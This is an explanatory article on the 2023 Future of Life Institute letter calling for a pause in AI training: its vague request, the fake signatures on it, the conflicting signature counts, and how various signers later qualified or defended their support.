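# Signers of the 2023 AI pause letter who later qualified their support or distanced themselves

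## What the letter asked for, and the false signatures

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter". FLI called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, two weeks earlier. The signers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk.

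The pause letter made news around the world because of who signed it, but the signatures also caused much of the trouble that followed. Impostors added the names of people who had never agreed to sign. Some real signers immediately said they disagreed with parts of the text, and others later explained that they had meant a general warning or had never expected a pause. Judging how much support the signatures expressed requires separating these groups, starting with what the letter asked for.

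### The request

The central request of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was for "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the long computation that produces a model, so labs could keep selling and using the models they already had. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium.

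FLI wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI. Outside experts would audit the protocols, and any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard borrowed from criminal law. Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers set up new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for synthetic content, auditing, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. FLI added that it did not want a pause on AI development in general. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a few days later, described the target as "a very small pool of actors" with the means to train such advanced systems.

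FLI gave a mixture of reasons, posed as questions about whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of civilization. Someone worried about misinformation and someone worried about extinction could each find a reason to sign. The phrase "existential risk", meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, appears in the titles of two works in the references but not in the body of the letter.

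Signers had to accept all of this or not sign. FLI says that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell, other AI experts and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, and that the other signers learned of it only when asked to sign.

### What "more powerful than GPT-4" meant

FLI's letter did not say how to measure an AI system's power. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, fairly criticized this omission in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI answered in its FAQ that the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy for the resulting system's power, so a pause "could, for example" cover runs above some threshold, but it did not propose a number.

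A specific limit on computation would have been hard to propose. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, noted on 31 March that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out details about the model. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used, so outsiders could only estimate the amount. Computation is also a rough proxy for capability, since a lab with better methods might surpass GPT-4 with a smaller training run. The letter leaves unclear whether that run would have broken the pause.

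The length of the pause was nearly as vague. The letter asked for "at least" six months with no stated end, and FLI conceded in the FAQ that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Signers could reasonably read the request as a six-month break or as a halt until somebody could show that the next systems were safe. FLI did not say who would do the verifying, or which governments should act and how soon. It published more detailed policy recommendations on 12 April, about two weeks after the letter became public.

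OpenAI may not have had to stop anything. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, and that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed it was.

This vagueness makes signers' later statements harder to judge. A signer who says he never wanted a complete halt may be retreating from the letter or describing a reading that its wording always allowed. The FAQ doesn't help much, because FLI prefaced it with a disclaimer that the answers do not necessarily reflect the signers' views. The computation threshold is FLI's interpretation, offered after most of the prominent signers had signed.

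### How false names reached the list

FLI personally approached researchers and people in industry, and *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that hundreds of them had signed weeks before the letter came out. Everyone else signed through a form on the letter's web page. At first, names entered there could appear on the public list before FLI had confirmed them.

FLI planned a coordinated release of the letter, which is dated 22 March, and gave it to reporters under embargo, so they could read it early but had to hold their stories until an agreed time. Know Your Meme's *Open Letter to Pause AI* dates the public release to 28 March. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, reported the letter for TIME at 12:01 a.m. New York time on 29 March, which looks like when the embargo ended. The letter had leaked by then. FLI says that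 it circulated on social media too early, and that people "maliciously" added false names before FLI was ready to publish it widely.

The signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were the first to attract attention. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, an article for the online publication Pirate Wires, reported that both names were at the top of the list before the embargo lifted. Altman's was the stranger of the two, since he would have been asking his own company to stop work. Perrigo also saw Altman's name appear briefly. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's vice-president, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it found out.

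False signatures still appeared after the tightening. Gorrell wrote that Altman's name came back after the embargo ended, and that on the same day the rapper Ja Rule "seems to have appeared" near the top. Gorrell's article is the only evidence for Ja Rule's appearance. VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also listed impersonations of Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta.

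LeCun's false signature was the most damaging because it was believable. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio, who did sign, and readers had no obvious reason to doubt that LeCun would too. Within hours of the letter's release, he wrote on Twitter that he had not signed it and disagreed with its premise. Altman and Gates, whose signatures were also false, criticised the letter as well. Altman said it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and Gates said that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem.

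FLI then stopped displaying new names. In a notice that Gorrell reproduced, it said it was still collecting signatures but would hold them back while its vetting caught up. It gave "high demand" as the reason and did not mention impostors.

### What FLI checked, and when

FLI told Motherboard, VICE's technology section, that the signers had been "independently verified through direct communication". The Guardian, however, reported that the letter had no verification procedure for signers at launch.

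The Guardian's version fits the events better, at least for the web form. If FLI had insisted on direct communication with every signer, it would not have listed Xi Jinping. But its claim is probably true of the people it invited itself, because it had been in touch with them. FLI's other statements were limited to this narrower claim. In the notice on the list, it vouched for the signatures "near the top", and in its FAQ of 31 March it likewise said that the signers at the top were genuine. Even that can only have become true after the clean-up, because Gorrell had found the fake Altman and Gates entries near the top.

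Most likely, FLI knew its invited signers by correspondence, let names from the form appear unchecked for a day or so while it deleted the fakes it noticed, and began holding names back around 29 March. Few signatures had outside confirmation at that stage. Gorrell noted that a Reuters reporter had confirmed that Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of the AI company Stability AI, had signed, while FLI's president, Max Tegmark, vouched for Bengio and Harari. Bengio also defended the pause at a press conference that Wednesday. Perrigo wrote that TIME could not verify every signature.

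The leak partly explains the false signatures, because it brought impostors to the form before FLI expected the public, and the first fakes date from that period. But it doesn't explain why Altman's name returned after the official release, when FLI already knew about the problem. The form published names before anyone had confirmed them, so it would have attracted pranksters whenever it opened. The early release mostly meant that FLI couldn't discover this privately.

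The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now checks signatures on its open letters much more strictly. On the page for another of its letters, it says that every published signature goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. It labels signers "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly said they signed.

### Why the totals differ

Published counts of the pause letter's signatures range from about 1,000 to more than 50,000. The letter gained signatures over time, but that explains only part of the range, because two different figures below come from the same day.

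| Date | Total | Given by | What it most likely counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28–29 March 2023 | more than 1,000 | Perrigo | names on display |
| about 29 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Gorrell | names on display |
| about 30 March 2023 | roughly 1,400 | Know Your Meme | names on display |
| 31 March 2023 | more than 1,800 | Reuters | names on display |
| 31 March 2023 | over 30,000 | Akhil | names submitted |
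| spring 2023 | over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec | names submitted |
| 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute | names published after vetting |

The last column is a fairly safe inference. FLI had said it was collecting names without showing them, so a reporter who looked at the page on 31 March would have seen a small fraction of the names FLI had received. VICE also gave "more than 30,000" within days of the release, presumably using FLI's figure.

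The drop from over 50,000 to 31,810 is much more likely to have happened because vetting removed duplicates, jokes and unconfirmed addresses than because people withdrew their names. If both figures counted the same thing, close to 20,000 people would have had to withdraw, which would have been a major story. The "nearly 35,000" that also appears in press accounts is probably a count of submissions from some point in between, though it is hard to be sure.

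The "30,000" that reporters repeated in the first week and the 31,810 on FLI's page today are similar largely by coincidence, because the first included names that nobody had yet checked. Neither figure measures how many signers had doubts.

### Four groups that press accounts run together

VICE reported in the first sentence of its article that signers had walked back their positions, that some notable signers were fake, and that many researchers disagreed with the letter. All three claims bear on the letter's credibility, but they concern different people.

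Altman, Gates, Xi and LeCun never signed the letter, so they did not withdraw support for it. Their denials are evidence that FLI's web form accepted false signatures.

Researchers whose work FLI had cited are also a separate case. Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Shiri Dori-Hacohen all objected, broadly because the letter drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. They were objecting to a letter that had used their research, not retracting support for it, though Reuters wrote in its headline that they "disown" the campaign. Tegmark replied that citing an author means claiming their support for only one sentence.

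That leaves the people who did sign and then expressed some distance from the letter, whether on the day or long afterwards. Their statements fall under three terms:

- A *reservation* is a disagreement with the letter that a signer stated when signing or within days.
- A *qualification* is a later statement that narrows what the signature meant, without taking it back.
- A *reversal* is a later statement that the signer regrets signing, withdraws the signature or now opposes the request.

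By this standard, "walked back" is too strong for Gary Marcus and Mostaque, the two signers VICE quotes. Both expressed reservations within days of the letter's release, but neither withdrew his name. Musk's remarks about his own signature came later and need separate treatment.

Cases are difficult when a signer describes, weeks or months later, what they thought when they signed. Many of the early signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed that spring did this. Such a statement counts as a qualification because of its date, even if it reports a doubt the signer had from the start. The date matters because memory is unreliable and because by then signers knew how the public had received the letter. FLI wrote in its FAQ that not all signers agreed with it "a hundred percent", and that this was fine.

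## Researchers who signed as a warning and did not expect a pause

Most of the evidence on why early signers signed comes from interviews and questionnaires by two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec. In spring 2023 they emailed the first hundred signers of the pause letter with public addresses. They also emailed nearly every early signer with an MIT connection, expecting that a message from another MIT address would at least reach the inbox. They asked for half-hour interviews and offered two questionnaires, one very short, to people with no time to talk. The 143 emails brought 37 contributions, and the students spoke with 21 signers. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

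Almost none of these researchers signed with much hope that labs would stop for six months, and a large majority didn't share the letter's apocalyptic fears. But all of them agreed with some of the letter, thought it was valuable and believed companies were developing AI too fast.

### Wanting a pause without expecting one

People often ask for things they don't expect to get, so this finding doesn't show how many signers supported the request. Robert O'Callahan, who worked at Google and wasn't part of the study, is a clear example of a signer who did. In *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter*, O'Callahan (2023) wrote on 3 April that he agreed with the letter and thought the actions it called for were very likely to do good. He added that confidence that the pause would happen was not one of his reasons for signing.

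Several people in the study held similar views. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought stepping back for a while would be "a particularly wise decision". Simon Mendelsohn, a software developer at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, wanted slower development to give humanity more time to prepare. One anonymous signer struggled to think of a time in history when a six-month cool-down would not have improved how people adopted a technology.

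James Koppel, who trains software engineers and worries most about existential risk, wanted much more than the six-month pause the letter asked for. He told Struckman and Kupiec that no system more powerful than GPT-4 is safe to develop, and that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity is reason enough not to build it.

Other signers disagreed with the request itself. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, research director of an AI institute at Northeastern University, thought it was "not the right one" and that the reasons for it were also wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". An anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter and didn't "buy into it all".

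Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who now runs a research firm, said he didn't believe that anyone who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". His claim is slightly too strong even for the study's own sample, since the students wrote "almost none". Perilli also said he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. That goes well beyond doubting that a pause was realistic, because the letter asked OpenAI to stop one kind of work.

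Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics and AI laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, said that people who sign such a document never accept all of it and have to judge it as a whole. For him, "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because companies didn't trust one another to stop. This doubt is compatible with wanting every lab to pause together.

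Signers who did not expect a pause disagreed about whether they wanted one. Koppel would have welcomed a halt, and Perilli would have opposed it.

### The developers, regulators and public they hoped to reach

Signers who expected no pause still thought that the letter could do some good, and Struckman and Kupiec sorted their hopes by audience.

Many interviewees were technologists who sympathised with the people building large models and blamed competition for the pace of development. Phillip Isola, an MIT researcher who had spent a year as a visitor at OpenAI, said that "market and evolutionary forces" were at work as well as money. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so even a cautious company has reason to keep going. Reiner thought a public letter could ease this a little by giving companies "some cover" for being careful. He believed they had slowed down, though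 he admitted there was no way to know. Perilli thought this was hopeless, arguing that people who see a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver artificial general intelligence will not let a group of researchers or ethicists get in the way.

Other signers wanted to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Alessandro Saffiotti, a computer scientist at Örebro University in Sweden, hoped to alert politicians as well as the public. Confidence in governments varied. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, thought governments generally understand technology only as a source of tax revenue. Isola was encouraged by how quickly the Biden administration was moving, but added that it would "probably mess it up".

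The public was the third audience, and the one signers were most likely to reach. Chuck Anderson, a machine-learning researcher at Colorado State University, complained that poorly reviewed papers and the popular press had misled people for years about what AI could do. Joe Kwon, who studies how to make models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy with the publicity "even if the moratorium failed". Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for work on human–computer interaction, stressed the "importance to go public".

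Baeza-Yates and Vardi, the two signers whose support looks strangest, cared more about who signed the letter than about its text. Baeza-Yates signed because the main signers gave it "a potential for public impact". Vardi valued it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was "too important to leave it to the free market". If publicity was the aim, the letter achieved it within a day or so, regardless of what the labs did next.

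### The harms they had in mind

"Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi told Struckman and Kupiec. He wouldn't say whether it was coming, but he thought people should deal with "the clear and present danger" first. Most of the others also talked about harms that were already happening or seemed close.

Signers often mentioned misinformation. Andrew Barto, who helped found reinforcement learning (training software through rewards), feared that propagandists would use AI to manipulate politics. Vardi said that algorithms choosing content for profit already showed people different realities. Edwards imagined a society in which nobody could believe anything that wasn't said face to face. Signers also worried about individual victims. Rosman mentioned criminals who clone a voice to fake a kidnapping, and Baeza-Yates brought up a suicide in Belgium that a chatbot may have encouraged.

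Most interviewees mentioned job losses but disagreed about how bad they would be. Rosman thought it unrealistic to retrain the newly unemployed fast enough and feared that mass unemployment could lead to violence. Alejandro Bernardin, a computational biologist in Chile, was generally optimistic. He could picture people having more time for music and family, but wondered who would pay them.

Reiner said that a few companies were close to being more powerful than the largest nation states. Winfield objected that these companies were making fortunes from publicly funded science. He was also angry that people in poorer countries screen disturbing posts for a tiny fraction of an ordinary Meta salary. Perilli worried about one small group deciding how a model should answer everyone on earth.

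A pause in training would have done little about many of these harms. GPT-4 would have stayed on sale under the letter's terms, and it could already write convincing phishing emails. Vardi said of this danger that "that horse has already left the stable". This is probably part of why someone could be seriously alarmed about AI and still think the letter asked for the wrong thing.

These signers differed less from the ones who feared extinction than it may appear, since both groups mostly traced their worries to companies releasing systems that nobody understood. Winfield called this "just bad engineering" and asked how people would feel about a railway that ran on the motto "move fast and break things". Barto explained that a system given an objective finds the best way to meet it, and that the result may be something people never wanted, because they couldn't know beforehand what the best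 solution would look like. This is the alignment problem, which is also the core of the argument that AI poses an existential risk, although Barto was describing it with lower stakes.

### What they wanted done

No interviewee thought that the free market could be trusted with AI on its own. Beyond that, their proposals varied enormously.

| Signer | What the signer favoured or raised |
|---|---|
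| James Koppel | no development of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Moshe Vardi, Phillip Isola and one anonymous signer | controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons (with varying degrees of certainty) |
| Benjamin Rosman | less public access to the largest models, oversight committees, and possibly size limits for models trained on certain domains |
| Andrew Barto | strong rules for industry that do not inhibit research |
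| Alan Winfield | shared standards, as in aviation |
| Alessandro Perilli | scrutiny of training data and methods, without stopping any company |

Vardi rejected almost every line of the letter, yet he raised the possibility of controls that would restrict developers far more than a six-month pause would. Disagreement with the letter is therefore a poor guide to how much restraint a signer wanted. Classing every signer who expressed doubts as a moderate would misrepresent Vardi, and Koppel even more.

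### How far to trust these answers

Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for an MIT course, and it was not peer reviewed. They describe the sample as exceptionally small and its bias as "unabashed". They also quote Yu-Ting Kuo, a retired Microsoft executive who, they note, never signed the letter.

The 37 contributors are about 0.1% of the signers FLI lists today, but the students were studying only the invited experts, who numbered in the hundreds. The response rate is a bigger problem. Only 26% of the people the students wrote to took part, and the other 106 may have been different. Signers with doubts may have been more likely to reply because they had more to explain, but enthusiasts like explaining themselves too. Even if all 106 had signed in the firm hope of a pause, close to a quarter of the people the students wrote to would still have had little such hope, which is a lot for a letter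 whose main request was a pause. The study is no guide to the tens of thousands who signed through the web form after reading the news, and who may well have been keener on the request.

The students also make little use of their numbers. The questionnaires captured the distinction that matters here by asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether a moratorium was necessary and, separately, whether it would happen. The students chart these ratings in an appendix, which covers only people who filled in a form, but in the main text they argue from quotations and write "almost none" and "more than a few" instead of giving counts. They also explain the race between companies through Moloch, a monster from an Allen Ginsberg poem whose name some writers use for destructive competition. Tegmark had blamed Moloch in a podcast interview that April, but no other signer brought up the name.

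The individual quotations are much more reliable, because every interviewee read and approved how the paper represented them. Hindsight could still have influenced what they said, since nearly all the quotations date from 20 April to 8 May, when the labs had not paused. O'Callahan's post is some evidence against this, because he already said on 3 April that he had no confidence in a pause.

Barto was still making the same argument in March 2025, when he and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award. Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment* quotes him from a Financial Times interview that week: "Releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is not good engineering practice." He compared it to testing a bridge by having people use it, almost exactly the comparison he had made to Struckman two years earlier. According to Heise's *Turing Award winners warn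 against current AI developments*, he also said in the interview that engineers are supposed to reduce the harm a technology does, and that he didn't see the companies doing this.

According to Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025), however, Barto and Sutton both considered current fears about AI overblown, and Barto expected benefits "assuming sufficient caution is taken". In a later interview with Brodsky, in *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, Barto called alignment "a non-trivial problem" for which he had no prescription, and saw no use in making human-level intelligence a goal. Taken alone, his bridge comparison could be mistaken for support for a pause, and his view that fears were overblown for a change of mind.

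Vardi's later remarks also resemble his earlier ones. In *עתיד הבינה המלאכותית*, a Hebrew interview with Avi Blizovsky (2026) for the Israeli science site Hayadan, he said that AI will have a much larger effect than the internet. He also said that "the complicated part is us." His worries included an investment bubble that could do serious economic damage when it bursts, and he described the anger of Americans who don't want data centres near their homes.

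### Whether they should have signed

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has criticised the letter and its press coverage. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she wrote that many signers did not think AI posed an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other risks that worried them.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* that open letters draw heavy press coverage, most of it about existential risk, and that other risks are played down as a result. They add that talk of doom can serve as marketing, because a product that could end the world must be powerful. If they are right, a professor who signed out of concern about phishing or job losses helped draw attention away from both, and may have helped AI companies promote their products.

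This criticism has some merit, because FLI published the names without the signers' reasons, and a reader in March 2023 could not tell why Vardi had signed and how his reasons differed from Koppel's. Struckman and Kupiec similarly complained that most signers had been put in a generic "letter supporter" category. But Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also oversimplify. They present the letter as one of two "existential risk" letters and quote only its question about nonhuman minds. The letter also asks about propaganda and jobs, so a signer who cared about propaganda could cite its text.

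The signers argued that the publicity justified signing an imperfect text. Hundreds of experts will never agree on every line, and anyone who waits for a perfect letter will sign nothing. Koppel said the aim was to "get as many people on board as possible with some common ground". This argument works well for Rosman, who agreed with the letter on balance, and for Kwon, who would have been glad of the proposed regulations. It is much weaker for Baeza-Yates, who rejected both the request and the reasons for it. That left him endorsing roughly the idea that AI deserved public attention, and signing the letter was a poor way to express it, because his signature also implied that he wanted labs to stop training large models. He and Vardi could have signed and published their objections the same day, which would have kept most of the publicity and avoided most of the confusion.

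Organisers can also avoid the problem by asking for less. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a letter urging Washington to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, without asking any company to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argued that this wording let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause", which was consistent with the letter.

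## Signers who objected in public to the pause or its wording

Gary Marcus, a psychology professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of large language models, announced his signature and his doubts together on the day the letter came out. Baeza-Yates and Vardi could have done much the same. VICE still presented Marcus as an example of signers' weakening support for the letter.

### The halt Marcus would have preferred

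About a month before the letter, Marcus and the Canadian member of parliament Michelle Rempel Garner had proposed their own moratorium. As Marcus later summarised it, companies would stop deploying AI widely but could continue research. The ban would last until governments had rules modelled on those for medicines, with phased roll-outs and safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use).

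FLI's pause would have applied to training. Under the Marcus and Rempel Garner plan, a lab could have trained GPT-5 immediately but couldn't have released it to millions of people until the new rules were in place.

Whether a pause in training or a ban on deployment is better depends on the danger. Marcus said he was less afraid of advances in the technology than of how people were behaving. He had expected Microsoft to withdraw its Bing chatbot after its bizarre conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose in February 2023, and was dismayed when the company patched it instead. A deployment ban could have covered Bing, but a pause in training would not have affected it. Timnit Gebru complained in VICE that the letter did not address the problems of GPT-4 itself. Marcus's plan addresses that complaint much better than FLI's does, although he soon attacked her institute for its reply to the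 letter.

A deployment ban is much less useful to someone who fears losing control of a system while it is still in the lab. Tegmark made a version of this argument in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti's (2023) interview with him for the news site Semafor. He also wanted a regulator like the one for drugs, but pointed out that governments restrict research on dangerous viruses long before there is a product to approve.

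The two positions later moved closer together. By September 2023, the Future of Life Institute was recommending that developers prove a powerful system safe before getting a licence to deploy it (*As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI*, 2023). It also recommended a register of large concentrations of computing power, which would extend oversight to training as well.

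### From "the spirit" to "held my nose"

Marcus wrote in his note on signing that he had no hand in drafting the letter and that there were "things to fuss over". His example was the GPT-4 threshold, which nobody could apply without knowing more about GPT-4. He still supported the letter's spirit, and told Reuters that "the letter isn't perfect, but the spirit is right." He took that spirit to be that people should proceed with caution until they understood the risks and benefits better, which many opponents of a moratorium could have agreed with.

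A day or two later, Marcus was defending the letter against what he called an immense amount of pushback. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he argued that readers should judge the letter by what it said, not who wrote it, that most critics had offered no alternative, and that many signers worried at least as much about short-term risks as long-term ones. He still thought that language models were unreliable and nowhere near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a human mind can. He accepted one criticism, that the letter was "hypey".

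He also played down the request, describing it as "a brief pause on one very specific project", presumably GPT-5. The letter had asked all labs to pause for at least six months.

In a third post, probably from early April, Marcus wrote that his "real reason" for signing was that it was time for people to speak up in a coordinated way, and that he hadn't thought the moratorium had a realistic chance. He said he had held his nose over the suggestion that AGI was imminent and over the threshold. He added that there was no obvious way to ensure compliance and that China might go ahead anyway.

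He gave a practical reason for signing anyway. FLI had finalised the letter and about 30 significant people had signed it by the time he saw it. Rather than push his own proposal, he chose to join a coalition that included Bengio, with whom he had publicly debated AI in 2019, and Musk, with whom he often disagreed. He was bitter that so many AI ethicists attacked the letter instead of joining.

His tone towards the letter got harsher over these posts, but he remained alarmed about AI. In the third post, he rated his worry at nine out of ten, up from six a year earlier. He also insisted that "no sane person" should oppose the letter's call to refocus research on making existing systems safer and more accurate.

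He still spoke as a signer that September, when he told FLI there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but not enough action. He said he was as concerned as before, "if not more so".

Marcus's recent remarks are about pausing in general, not the letter. In a June 2026 post on X, he wrote that it is "not literally impossible to pause or slow down", and that doing so is a choice. This is at least less skeptical than his 2023 doubts about compliance and China, though saying that labs could pause does not amount to asking them to.

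### Emad Mostaque

Mostaque's objection was blunter because it was to the pause itself. On 29 March, Kahn (2023) listed him in Fortune among the signers, as founder and chief executive of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Within days, VICE quoted a tweet in which he said he didn't think "a six month pause is the best idea". He also didn't agree with everything else in the letter, but he thought it contained "some interesting things".

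VICE printed only that one sentence from Mostaque, in which he didn't specify which things interested him or what he would have done instead. Marcus cited him approvingly the same week for describing how people working on the technology saw it, then complained that the top labs had almost no transparency, governance or safeguards. That suggests the two men agreed about the risk, but it is weak evidence of what Mostaque wanted done.

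Mostaque's tweet counts against the cynical theory that companies trailing OpenAI signed to slow it down. He ran a competitor and had something to gain from a pause, yet he told the public that the pause was a poor idea.

He doesn't seem to have explained his 2023 signature since. But he signed FLI's October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it is hard to portray him as having turned against restraint.

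### No withdrawals on record

Apart from Musk, no signer appears to have said publicly that they regretted signing, asked FLI to remove their name, or come to oppose a pause they had once supported.

The lack of reported recantations is decent evidence about the famous signers, since reporters were looking for defections from the first day and would have covered any they found. It is very little evidence about the rest. Someone who quietly asked FLI to delete their name would leave no public trace, and most people who change their minds about a petition never mention it. Signers who still agree with every word would probably say nothing either.

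### Signers who stood by the letter

Bengio's *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, written soon after he signed, was the fullest defence of the letter. He wrote that he wanted to alert the public to the need to slow AI development. He said he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but progress had been faster than he expected and competition after ChatGPT was making companies less careful.

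Bengio called the hope of persuading the tech giants "slim". He said he was fundamentally optimistic about technology, "despite what this letter may suggest", and distanced himself from much of what longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) had written about existential risk. He thought the likely danger was humans misusing AI tools, not GPT-4 acting on its own. Some of these reservations resemble the doubts of the researchers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed.

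But he never withdrew his support for the request. When asked whether a six-month pause would be futile, he replied that people could say the same of efforts against climate change, where each step still reduces the damage. He thought it obvious that society must accept "a certain slowdown in technological progress" in exchange for safety. He also suspected that many people inside the companies wanted regulation, because the less cautious firms had the advantage.

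Tegmark, who led the effort, was no more hopeful than the people he recruited, telling Albergotti six months later, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." His main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many feared being called Luddites. By that standard, he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter". Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) similarly concluded that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be winning a longer battle over public opinion.

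Tegmark's recollection that he never expected the request to succeed deserves some caution, because it would be a convenient thing for the organiser to say after it failed. But it fits what O'Callahan and Bengio wrote in the spring, and Tegmark did not disown the request. In the same interview he said that safety standards would themselves "lead to a pause on some of the things that are happening now".

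To mark six months since the letter, FLI published statements from eight signers: Bengio, Russell, Wozniak, Harari, Marcus, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Harvard political scientist Danielle Allen, and Rachel Bronson, who ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. None of them expressed regret. Russell compared governments' response before the letter to an out-of-office reply to an email warning of an alien invasion, and said they had now read the email. Wozniak wanted rules that hold human beings responsible for harm. Tallinn said he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known and to see how people responded.

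None of the eight renewed the call for a pause in training. They asked instead for regulation, accountability or faster action by governments. FLI chose these signers and was promoting regulation that week, so they may not have mentioned a pause because of what FLI asked them for. Still, if the pause had mattered most to them, they would naturally have complained about its failure, and only Marcus sounded disappointed.

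Anthony Aguirre, by then FLI's executive director, disputed that the letter had been symbolic, saying in the same release that it "wasn't just a warning" because it had proposed policies. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) admitted in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had if anything sped up. He called the letter's policy measures "more urgent than ever" but did not repeat the call for a six-month pause. He had concluded that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside", the letter's fallback if labs would not stop by themselves.

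In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further than the pause letter with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it. The page now shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

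The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Mostaque among the signers, and The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* adds Harari. The institute's selection doesn't include Marcus, but it names only 19 people, so his absence doesn't show whether he signed.

The 2025 statement differs enough from the 2023 letter that signing it did not quite renew the earlier signature. It has no end date, so in duration it is much stronger than a six-month pause. But it would let labs train systems far beyond GPT-4 as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. Someone who disliked the 2023 threshold, or thought six months pointless, could sign the new statement without contradiction, and Mostaque may have seen it that way.

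### What a signature commits a person to

The case for holding signers to the letter's specific request starts with its wording. Each signer joins the "we" in "We call on all AI labs" to pause. That request was also the part the public heard, and a long list of names carries weight only if readers can assume the signers want what the letter asks for. Signing was voluntary, and some people who liked the idea of a pause declined because they disagreed with other parts of the text. It seems unfair to them if a signature could mean anything from full agreement to general sympathy.

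Signing the letter also carried a practical risk for people who believed that nobody knew how to write protocols that would make AI systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. If the labs had paused, written some protocols and announced that their systems now met that standard, these signers would have wanted to object. The labs could then reasonably have asked them why they had signed a letter calling for such protocols.

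However, an open letter is meant to build a coalition, and its signers can't each edit the text line by line. Marcus had a choice between a finished letter and no letter. If everyone with a better proposal had refused to sign, the public would have seen a few experts with incompatible plans and concluded that researchers were not worried. The details can be worked out afterwards. According to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on AI risk, the blogger Scott Alexander and others made this argument for the 2025 statement. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had objected that the statement gave no detail on how a moratorium would work, and they replied that a statement of consensus motivates people to work out the policy.

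That defence suits the 2025 statement better than the pause letter, which the Center for AI Safety described as calling for "a specific policy on a clear time frame". The pause letter named a measure, a threshold and a minimum length, so readers had reason to take it literally. Marcus's own rule that people should judge the letter by what it says also supports a literal reading. So does Bengio's remark that signing does not bind a person to the other signers' opinions, since his reason was that the letter was about "a specific subject".

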